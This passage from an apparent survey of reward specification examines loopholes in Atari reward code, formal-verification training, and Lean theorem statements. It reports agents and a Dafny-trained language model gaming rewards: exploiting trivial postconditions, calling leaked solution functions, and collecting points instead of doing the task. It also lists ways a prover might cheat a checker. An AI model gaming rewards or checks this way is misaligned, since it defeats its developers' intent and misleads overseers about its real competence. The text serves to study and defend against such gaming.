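In Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers. The directly generated reward used a ready-made function, is_on_top. According to its comment, the function detects overlap, but it only tests whether the top left corner of one object is inside the other. A submarine that touches a diver with its right-hand end therefore gets no reward. When asked for relations first, the model wrote its own overlap test without this flaw, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

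The Skiing code has a loophole that Kaufmann and colleagues do not mention. Its function check_gate_passage is supposed to detect when the skier passes between two flags, but it compares only horizontal positions. It therefore counts a skier far above a gate as passing through it at every step in which the skier is horizontally between the flags. Each such step gives a reward of 0.5, so with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a skier who stops there for good gets a discounted return of 50. The very low scores are consistent with a skier who stops, but they don't prove it, since agents trained on the real score also did worse than random.

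Kaufmann and colleagues cite check_gate_passage as an example of how readable the generated rewards are. A reader who compares the function's code with its name can find the error in a minute. This readability is an advantage over a reward network, but only if someone checks the code.

Some loopholes in the code did no harm. The Pong reward gives 1 for winning a point and 0.1 whenever the ball touches either paddle, so a rally of more than ten hits earns more reward than winning a point. The agents still won by an average of 16 points.

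### Changing the game after training

Hiding Pong's opponent exposed a shortcut in one game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with HackAtari, a set of more than 200 changes to Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or only alter its appearance, so a player who understands the game should do at least as well as before. All the agents trained on the original games with the score as their reward, so the experiment tests what agents see and how they learn.

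The table gives scores before and after a change for agents that learn from pixels by three standard methods.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

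About 130 people also took part, each practising one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the original and a changed version. Their scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games and lower in two.

Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo also removes the points for punching them, which could explain part of the fall in score. But the agents also did not climb to the joey, even though the way was now safe and reaching it still earned points. This suggests that they had gamed the scoring, getting their high scores by punching monkeys instead of climbing.

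Colour changes barely affected agents that received objects instead of pixels, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in their performance. The concept-bottleneck agents lost the least performance, dropping 20% overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games used in the human study. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of those 15 games, yet its average over all the changed games remained above that of expert human players.

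An object list removes irrelevant colours and backgrounds, so an agent cannot base a shortcut on them, but it still contains every regularity in how the objects move. For example, "the opponent's paddle is level with the ball" is a relation between objects, so an agent that sees relations can exploit it at least as easily as one that sees pixels.

### What "left of" means in each game

The concept-bottleneck agents used the same distance functions in every game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRAIL* that predicates such as "left of" are harder to share between games. Their agents follow rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder".

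In Kangaroo, "left of" has to require that both objects are on the same floor. If it compared only horizontal positions, a mother at position 60 would count as left of a ladder at 130 on the floor above, and the rule would send her right, away from the ladder at 20 that she can climb. Seaquest should not have this requirement, because the submarine can move up and down freely and a diver at another depth is still worth steering towards. In Skiing, the relevant point is midway between two flags, and the skier has to react before reaching them.

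Engineers used to define predicates such as "left" separately for each game. GRAIL instead trains a small network for each predicate, which takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to raise the agent's reward and to match a rough definition that a language model writes. Without that definition, the networks could swap "left" and "right", which would be a reasoning shortcut.

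Shindo and colleagues first trained the agents in simplified games without enemies, where only major achievements such as reaching the joey earned a reward. The table gives the average returns.

| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, fixed | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude, fixed | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
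| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their predicates diverged from the language model's definitions, but some predicates diverged too far. One version of "left of the ladder" was true of positions near a ladder on another floor, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. Shindo and colleagues found that this typically happened when training gave the language model's definitions too little weight.

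The predicates in GRAIL affect only the agent's choice of action, and the game supplies the reward. A designer who used them in a relational reward would have to freeze them first or train them on something other than that reward, because the easiest way for a network to raise a reward that depends on its own output is to output "true" everywhere.

In the full games, rules written in readable relations did not stop agents from collecting points instead of doing the task. Shindo and colleagues froze the predicates and trained the rest of the agent with 20 points for completing a level and 1 for every other reward the game gives, so 21 small rewards were worth more than a completed level. In Kangaroo, GRAIL starting from Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert predicates. In Seaquest, the agent with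 expert predicates had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL starting from GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains the same agent on the same game, once with a numeric score and once with a logical formula, and counts how often the agent exploits each reward. OCALM comes closest, but it measures success by the game score. That is reasonable in Pong and Freeway, where the score rises when the agent does the task better. In Kangaroo, this measure would count punching monkeys as success and might penalise a reward that sent the mother straight to her joey.

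The rewards in Skiing and Kangaroo were also graded quantities given at every step, and OCALM's programs mixed yes-or-no relations with progress scores and hand-picked weights. Neither is the kind of formula that proponents of relational rewards have in mind. The skier who stopped between the flags shows that using relations is not enough to make rewards like these safe, but it does not show what would happen with a reward of 1 for having passed through every gate.

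No one retested the OCALM agents on changed games either. An agent rewarded for "the ball has passed the enemy" could learn to follow the enemy's paddle, as an agent rewarded with points did, because both rewards arrive at the same moments. More recent work also varies how the agent represents objects. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and tests agents from 13 Atari games on HackAtari's changes.

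Kangaroo would be a good game to start with. Researchers could train one group of agents on the score, another on the distance to the joey, and a third on a single reward for reaching the joey, then count rescues with and without the monkeys. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games so that researchers can edit their rules and objects directly, which should make such experiments much easier to run.

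## Training against program specifications and theorem statements

Much of the gaming described so far depended on an error in checking whether a fact was true, such as measuring a height at the wrong point or testing only one corner for overlap. Verified programming removes most of these errors. The reward comes from a *verifier*, a program that accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets a *specification*. The specification is a first-order formula about inputs and outputs. A *sound* verifier never accepts code that breaks the specification, so a model trained with one has little left to exploit except the specification itself. This makes verified programming a demanding test of the idea that logical rewards resist gaming.

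Verifiers reject correct code when they can't find a proof in time. The model then misses reward it should have received, but this doesn't give it a loophole to exploit.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification has two parts. The *precondition* is what the program may assume about its input, and the *postcondition* is what it must guarantee about its output. A program P meets the specification if

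$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Pre}(x)\rightarrow \text{Post}(x,P(x))\big).$$

A sorting function receives a list a of whole numbers and should return the sorted list b. If the postcondition requires only that b be in order, the one-line program b := [] meets it by returning an empty list. GenProg's repair exploited the same gap, but it only had to pass a set of tests. Here the verifier proves that the program meets the postcondition for every possible input, so running it on more inputs against the same condition would never expose the fault.

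To close the gap, the postcondition must also require b to be a rearrangement of a, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both:

$$\forall v\,\big(\text{count}(v,b)=\text{count}(v,a)\big).$$

If a specification requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input, each list of whole numbers has only one possible output, so no wrong answer can pass. A program that meets the specification can still be uselessly slow. It could try every ordering of the list until it finds one that is in order, which for ten different numbers takes up to 3.6 million attempts.

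A model that can edit the precondition can make the specification easier to satisfy. If it adds "a is empty", the program only has to work for empty lists. If it adds "false", no input meets the precondition and every program passes. Researchers who train models to write programs therefore usually fix the specification in advance.

### Rewarding programs that verify

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to fill in missing code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Tan used 618 programming puzzles for training and 265 for testing, each with a formal specification. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if the model changed the precondition or postcondition, or used a command such as "assume false",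 which lets Dafny prove anything.

The average reward on the test puzzles rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Tan reports this as a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the share of programs that verified may have been slightly lower, because programs that compiled but did not verify also earned some reward. If every program compiled, 53.4% of them verified.

Tan then read the model's answers to five test puzzles, which the training software had recorded at regular intervals. The answers had become short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. They followed three patterns.

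| Pattern | Weakness in the task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition allows almost any answer | Returned a constant |
| Leaked solution | The specification contains a function that computes the answer | Called that function |
| Compiling without verifying | Code that compiles earns 0.1 | Wrote standard templates that compile |

Tan gives no counts for these patterns, and five puzzles are too few to estimate how common each one was across the test set.

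In a puzzle about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program always returned zero. This is specification gaming, since the program satisfies the postcondition without solving the puzzle.

The leaked solutions are different. One puzzle asked how much of a farm's area remains after some land is taken away. Its specification defined a function RemainingFarmArea(a, b), equal to ab − a − b + 1, and required the program's result to equal the function's value. The model's program called that function. It gives the right area for every farm, so it would satisfy a user. It counts as gaming only because Tan wanted the puzzle to teach the model to construct an algorithm.

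Leaks of this kind make it harder to repair weak specifications. The surest way to rule out every wrong answer is to define the right one, but if the definition is executable, the model can call it. Sorting avoids this problem because a specification can require the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input without giving a method for sorting.

Tan also proposes a *hack rate*, the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden command. The cowbell and farm programs would both count as honest successes, because they do neither and satisfy the specification as written.

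### Filtering out weak specifications

Tan then removed bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the natural-language description, and for how much of the solution it leaked. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, some of which still leaked a little of the solution. It kept 29% of the 677 tasks from the collection used in the first experiment and 58% of the tasks from other collections.

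Tan trained the 7-billion-parameter model again on the filtered tasks. In a third experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task.

| Experiment | Measure on test tasks | Before training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
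| Filtered tasks, 30B model, four attempts | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Tan's abstract describes the filtered results as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%. These are the final results of the second and third experiments, which differ in the model, the number of attempts, the training reward and the measure. Tan warns that they do not isolate the effect of the error messages. The third model's improvement, from 5.4% to 31.1%, is easier to interpret. Most of it came from better first attempts. In a sample of 320 recorded test attempts, 87 verified on the first try and only three more after a correction.

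The fall from 0.539 to 0.097 also does not measure the amount of gaming in the first experiment, because the filter removed easy tasks along with faulty ones, the remaining tasks came from eight collections instead of one, and the model had to answer in a new format.

The fall does show what honest specifications cost in training. Tan's learning method compares eight programs for the same task and learns only if their rewards differ. If the reward is simply 1 or 0 and each program independently has a probability p of success, the eight rewards differ with probability

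$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

When training compares eight attempts at the same task, the model learns from that task only if some attempts pass and others fail. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance of such a mix is 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is one in a hundred. A weak specification makes a task much easier to pass, so early in training the model learns more from exploitable tasks than from hard ones with sound specifications. Removing the exploitable tasks makes the reward more accurate but leaves the model less to learn from.

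The filter uses a language model to judge whether a formula matches its description. Some weak specifications probably remain, and Dafny cannot detect them because it has no access to what the designer meant.

### When the model writes the specification

The risk is greater if a model also writes the formula it has to satisfy. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from a collection of programs that earlier researchers had translated from Dafny into Verus, a verifier for Rust. Many of the programs had preconditions and postconditions that were true whatever the code did, which made them trivial to verify. A language model judged each program five times, with slightly different instructions, and a majority vote left 67 tasks. The tasks were meant for testing a system that repairs proofs, not for training, but the trivial programs would still have inflated its success rate.

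*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. The model receives a program without its specification and must add one that Dafny can verify. The postcondition "ensures true", which every output meets, always verifies, because Dafny checks that the specification allows everything the program does but not whether it also allows things the program never does.

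The reward in SpecRL has four parts: 0.05 for an answer that contains readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. Without further rules, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial conditions such as "ensures true" and "requires false". They also give zero to answers that alter the program or contain "assume" statements.

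Nontrivial conditions can still be weak, so the last part of the reward measures how much a specification rules out. Before training, a language model generates inputs for each program, and the researchers run the program to get the correct outputs. The language model then generates wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. The score is the fraction of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

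For a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, the tests could include 14, 100 and 3 as wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 as a wrong output for the empty list. The table assumes that Dafny verifies each specification.

| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Ensures true" | Not tested | 0 |
| If the list is not empty, the output is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
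| The output must also be an element of the list | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The output must also be −1 if the list is empty | 4 of 4 | 1 |

A graded score can keep improving a specification after a yes-or-no test has stopped helping. Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL, which uses a graded score, with a yes-or-no reward for specifications that Dafny can prove are at least as strong as a reference. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires only that a matching item exists whenever the program returns true, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. The model trained with the yes-or-no reward added a condition about the first item in the list, which earned full reward but rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. The SpecRL model required the program to return true exactly when a match exists,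 which rejected all eight.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's specifications rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs under the full reward and 19.1% without the score for wrong outputs. Without the reward for verification, they rejected 29.4%, but the share of specifications that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write conditions that ruled out many outputs, whether or not Dafny could prove them true of the program. The extreme case would be "ensures false", which rejects every output, including the correct one.

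Each part of the reward therefore limits the exploit that the other would encourage. The experiments did not include a run without the ban on trivial conditions, so they don't show how often the model would write "ensures true" if allowed. A ban on particular phrases could also miss disguised versions such as "the output equals itself", which would reject no wrong outputs but still earn 0.50 for verifying.

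The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved on contest programs that were not in its training data. The share of its answers that verified rose from 5.4% to 10.4%, and the share of wrong outputs that its answers rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. The share of specifications that Dafny could prove at least as strong as the reference also rose, from 2.9% to 5.9%. This suggests that the model learned more than how to reject typical test cases, which is all that training on one set of wrong outputs might have taught it.

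A specification with a perfect score can still be wrong in two ways. The tests are finite, so it can reject every wrong output they include and still allow another. More seriously, SpecRL gets the outputs it treats as correct by running the program. If a sorting program has a bug that makes it always return an empty list, SpecRL gives its highest reward to a specification that requires an empty list.

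### Theorem statements that were easier than intended

In mathematics, the formula is the statement of a theorem, and a proof assistant such as Lean accepts it only with a valid proof. In the following cases, AI systems searched for proofs of statements that turned out to be faulty or easier than their authors intended. Nobody had trained the systems with those statements as rewards, so the cases don't show gaming learned from a reward. But developers also train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and if a statement in the training data were faulty, the same easy proofs would earn the reward.

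The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is still open, shows how small a fault can be. For every whole number n > 2, it claims that there are whole numbers 1 ≤ x < y < z with

$$\frac{4}{n}=\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{z}.$$

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down. If someone writes the conjecture with natural numbers and forgets this, 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and so are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the conjecture is trivially true. (For n = 3 or 4, the denominators 1, 2 and 3 work.) If someone instead uses ordinary fractions but leaves out the hypothesis n > 2, the conjecture is trivially false. For n = 1, the three fractions would have to add up to 4, but their sum can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. Lean would accept a proof of either result, but mathematicians would learn nothing about the real conjecture from either.

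The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) told an online forum of Lean users that an AI system called Aristotle had proved problem 124 by itself. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, replied that the first step was to confirm that the Lean statement was right.

Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that the statement matched Erdős's wording of the problem in at least one source. But Erdős had published two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, from two obscure problem collections of 1997, and the proof did not seem to settle the harder one, from a paper of 1996. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant to state the harder version in the collections too, but miswrote it. If so, the mistake was in the 1997 text itself, and checking the Lean statement against that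 text would not have revealed it.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In December 2025 they ran an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and a second AI step discarded most of them. Mathematicians graded 200 of the remaining answers as definitely right or wrong.

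| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that missed the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Nearly four in five of the correct answers therefore solved the wrong problem. The usual cause was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meaning it uses, but Aletheia had not received those explanations. In other cases the wording was flawed. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the flaw was already in the paper.

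Formal verification can help somewhat with such difficulties, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it cannot. A Lean statement fixes one meaning for each term, so a system can't substitute an easier one. But whoever writes the statement has to choose the right meaning, and that choice can decide the answer. For example, Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of numbers, which mathematicians define in several ways. An AI system disproved the problem under one definition and proved part of it under another, and it remains open under a third.

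### Guarding the statement as well as the proof

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI that includes precautions against both faulty statements and invalid proofs. It has 68 conjectures, all written in Lean, that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove each conjecture or its negation.

Bloom was well placed to choose the statements. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that, when building his website, he had to work out the most sensible version of problems Erdős had left unclear. Fifty of the benchmark's statements came from a public library, and where the library had several for one problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented it. An automatic system wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each of them. When a problem could mean several things, he chose the version closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

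The benchmark then uses a program called Comparator to check submitted proofs. It assumes that the AI system may be trying to cheat.

| Possible cheat | Defence |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to a trusted copy |
| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition it uses must match the trusted copy |
| Assume the conclusion as an axiom | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
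| Switch off Lean's proof checker | Comparator checks the whole proof again, in isolation |

These defences depend on Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks every step of a proof, and the kernel can have bugs. *AI-assisted Collatz conjecture disproof fails, exposing critical Lean 4 kernel bug* reports one that let the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The Lean team fixed it about an hour after a researcher reported it. A bug like this is a loophole, but one repair closes it for every theorem, while each mistake in a statement has to be found separately.

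Comparator's tests cannot check whether a statement means what Erdős meant, so that depends on Bloom's judgement. Accepting disproofs makes mistakes in a statement more serious, because disproving one that is false for a trivial reason, such as a missing "n > 2", would count as solving the problem.

The results suggest that Bloom's choices were sound. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and four other models settled none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, brought its total to five, and Bloom wrote an explanation of the mathematics behind each solution. GPT-6 Astra also completed 172 more attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without settling any. The models would probably have settled statements with trivial loopholes quickly, so the failures are some evidence that few such loopholes remain.

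## Finding loopholes before training

If a reward is a formula, its designer can search it for loopholes before training an agent on it. Programs can generate situations that make the formula true, and people can read it and look for what it leaves out. The programs do this well, though an example with just three blocks on a table is enough to show their limits. People who only read the formula do much worse.

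### Four automatic checks on three blocks

A table holds a red, a blue and a green block. The green block starts on top of the blue one, and the red block stands beside them. The robot can pick up any block with nothing on top of it and put it on the table or on another uncovered block. It can also sweep such a block off the edge of the table, out of the camera's view. The designer wants the red block on the blue one, but writes a general formula that will also work on other tables, "every red block is on a blue block":

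$$\forall x\,\big(\text{red}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{blue}(y)\wedge\text{on}(x,y))\big).$$

Counting those in which some or all blocks are gone, there are 26 possible arrangements.

The simplest check is *satisfiability*, which tests whether any arrangement makes the formula true. A solver needs the formula and background rules, such as a limit of one block directly on top of another. The check catches rewards that no agent could earn. If two of the three blocks were red and all three had to stay on the table, the solver would find no solution, because the blue block can't hold both red ones.

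A satisfiability check doesn't detect a formula that is too permissive, since a formula that is always true passes. Even the impossible case passes if the background rules include sweeping, because the robot can sweep one red block away and stack the other. The example the solver returns is therefore more useful than the pass-or-fail result.

*Vacuity checking* comes from model checking, a technique for proving that every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. Once a formula has passed, the checker replaces part of it with something harder to satisfy and tests it again. If the new formula also passes, the replaced part made no difference. In the block formula, the checker could replace everything after the arrow with "false", so that the formula means "nothing is red". This new formula fails when the red block is on the blue one, so the original was true for the right reason. It passes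 when the red block is on the floor, so the original was only vacuously true.

Hardware engineers have used such checks for decades. IBM researchers reported in 1997 that about a fifth of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) extends the check to every part of a formula and generates examples that satisfy the formula non-vacuously.

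This kind of vacuity check needs behaviour to examine, and before training there is no policy to produce it. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a way to check the specification itself, which takes no more computation than simple checks of its properties. But the block formula isn't inherently vacuous, because the part about blue blocks changes the result in four of the 26 arrangements. Neither check would flag a robot that swept the green block off the table and then stacked the other two, since the red block really would be on the blue one.

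A *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can supply behaviour to inspect before training. The designer uses it to find the lowest-cost plan that satisfies the formula. Discounting favours short plans, so this plan is a reasonable guess at what a well-trained agent will do. If every action has the same cost, the planner returns a single action, which is to sweep the red block off the table.

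The designer can repair this, as with the doors earlier, by listing the red blocks before the episode starts. Write red₀(x) for "x was on that list". The planner now needs two actions. It finds two equally cheap plans, one that moves the green block to the table and one that sweeps it onto the floor. A planner that returns only one plan might return the harmless one, so the designer should ask for all the cheapest plans. To rule out sweeping, the designer also lists every block and requires each to be present at the end, meaning on the table or in a stack on it:

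$$\forall x\,\big(\text{red}_0(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{blue}(y)\wedge\text{on}(x,y))\big)\;\wedge\;\forall x\,\big(\text{block}_0(x)\rightarrow\text{present}(x)\big).$$

| Formula | Arrangements accepted | Cheapest plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 26 | Sweep red away |
| Red blocks listed | 4 of 26 | Move green to the table, then stack red; or sweep green away, then stack red |
| All blocks listed and present | 3 of 26 | Move green to the table, then stack red |

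The planner found these loopholes only because its list of actions included sweeping. If the engineer had left it out, the planner would have returned the intended plan on the first attempt, and the formula would have looked sound.

The fourth check makes a small change to correct behaviour and tests whether the formula rejects the changed version. SpecRL's score for rejecting wrong outputs, described in the previous section, is a check of this kind. In the block example, the correct result is the red block on the blue one, with the green block on the table.

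| Change to the correct result | Original | Red blocks listed | All blocks listed and present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red moved to the table | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red and blue swapped | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red swept away | **Accepts** | Rejects | Rejects |
| Green swept away | **Accepts** | **Accepts** | Rejects |
| Green put on top of red | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A person has to know which changes make the result wrong. The result in the last row may be acceptable, or the designer may have wanted the red block on top, and no program can tell which from the formula. The check also misses any change that nobody thought to try. This hardly matters with three blocks, because the repaired formula accepts only three arrangements and the designer can look at all of them, but a kitchen has far too many arrangements for that.

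### The loophole in "on"

All four checks treat on(x, y) as a symbol that becomes true when the robot puts x on y. If the labelling function counts a red block as stacked while the gripper is still pressing it in place, the list of true atoms is the same as for a finished stack, so no check that works from that list can distinguish the two, however many arrangements it tries.

To find this loophole, the designer has to replace the symbol with its definition. Temporal logic modulo theories allows this because its atoms can contain arithmetic. The simple definition of "on" given earlier allows a horizontal gap of 2 cm and a vertical gap of 0.5 cm, so a solver asked for an extreme case could return a red block floating half a centimetre above the blue one and 2 cm off centre. The designer would then see that the definition doesn't require the blue block to hold the red one up.

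The solver still uses only the quantities it is given, so it can't find a loophole that depends on grip force unless someone has modelled grip force. Song and colleagues avoided some of this modelling by building suspicious situations in the simulator and running the checker's code on them. If a trained network judges whether one object is "on" another, there is no short definition to substitute, and the designer has to go back to testing images.

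### Checking the policy after training

A model checker can also examine a finished policy before deployment. It combines the policy with a model of the environment to get the probability of moving from each state to every other, then uses these to calculate the probability that a formula comes true, taking every reachable state into account.

Model checking a trained policy can reveal rare behaviour that testing would miss. Suppose a policy trained on the version with only the red blocks listed sweeps the green block away in one episode out of a hundred. A tester who watches 100 episodes has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model checker would report that the red block ends up on the blue one with probability 1, and that a block leaves the table with probability 0.01. But it would compute the second figure only if someone supplied a formula for it.

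The method needs an accurate model of the environment, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of objects. Errors in the labelling function also carry over into its results. If the policy presses the red block against the blue one in every episode, and on(red, blue) is wrongly labelled true at the end of each, the model checker correctly calculates from those labels a success probability of 1. Detecting the fault would take a second formula that uses a different measurement, such as the force on the gripper.

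### How well people read formulas

Researchers often call temporal logic "interpretable" and assume that people can therefore check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made this kind of claim without testing it on people, so they tested it with 62 participants.

Each participant saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. They also saw a rule in signal temporal logic that limited the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win and, if not, whether the rule was impossible to obey or some plan could obey it and lose. The last case is a loophole. Participants checked for loopholes by eye, roughly as a planner does by search.

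Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to approve rules, so more often than not they were right about sound rules and wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one plan that wins.

Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only obstacle. Participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, did somewhat better. But they were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

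In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Their 55 participants judged similar rules in a simpler game, choosing between two answers: the robot would always win, or it could lose. Two groups had to draw paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the rule to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed the rule to reject it. For one of these groups, a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a single run against a formula, blocked any path that broke the rule.

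| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing would have scored 50% here, so the gap between this result and the 45% is smaller than it looks. Without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate.

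One participant in this study looked for loopholes by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether the rule would allow it. This is the right approach, and a program can apply it more thoroughly. Hurley and colleagues propose automatically searching for paths that only just satisfy the formula and showing these edge cases to reviewers. Tools that show examples already exist. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous driving situations in signal temporal logic, reports that one such tool helped even people with a background in logic refine their formulas.

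### Common misreadings

Some mistakes in writing logical formulas are common enough to have names. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic in *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), and found that most errors arose in translating English into formulas, which a designer also has to do when writing a reward in logic.

One misreading concerns the operator "until", written U. The formula x U y means that y becomes true at some step and that x is true at every step before it. It places no condition on x from then on, but many people assume that x must become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, illustrates why with two English sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. "The robot won't leave the dock until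 its battery is full" doesn't settle whether it leaves at once. If a designer writes the first sentence as motor_on U at_destination, a robot that arrives and leaves its motor running forever earns the full reward.

Another mistake is to leave out the "always" operator, G. The formula r → F b means that if the red light is on at the first step, the blue light comes on then or later. People write it when they mean G(r → F b), which applies the condition at every step. An agent can satisfy the shorter formula by keeping the red light off at the first step, whatever it does with either light afterward.

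### Judging examples instead of formulas

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called PICK that spares people from reading formulas at all. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the requirement in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. The tool finds concrete examples on which the candidates disagree, and shows them two at a time.
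3. The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool counts the answer for or against every candidate.
4. A candidate that gets two votes against it is out. The process ends when one candidate with enough support remains, or none.

If none remains, either the candidates were all wrong or the user's answers were inconsistent. Both are worth knowing before training.

For temporal logic, the examples were sequences of coloured lights, and the participants were recruited online and were not expected to know the logic. The candidate formulas had been written by trained people in two earlier studies, and included one correct formula for each problem. Over three problems, these participants ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time. The trained people had written it 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other.

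The comparison somewhat favors PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK always had the right one among its candidates. The newcomers did significantly better on only one of the three problems, but they matched the trained people after classifying a median of 8 to 13 examples per problem.

Prasad and colleagues made a fairer comparison in two other languages, using the same list of candidates for everyone. One group chose directly from the list, while another classified examples without seeing it. Three of the problems were access-control policies, which state who may do what to which documents. In another problem, participants needed a pattern that matched valid calendar dates, and the right answer was to reject every candidate.

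| Problem | Chose from the list | Classified examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting policy | 40% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 64% |
| Dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 66% |

Each group had 50 people. The groups differed significantly only on accounting and dates. The dates result matters most here because it shows people noticing that every formula offered was wrong.

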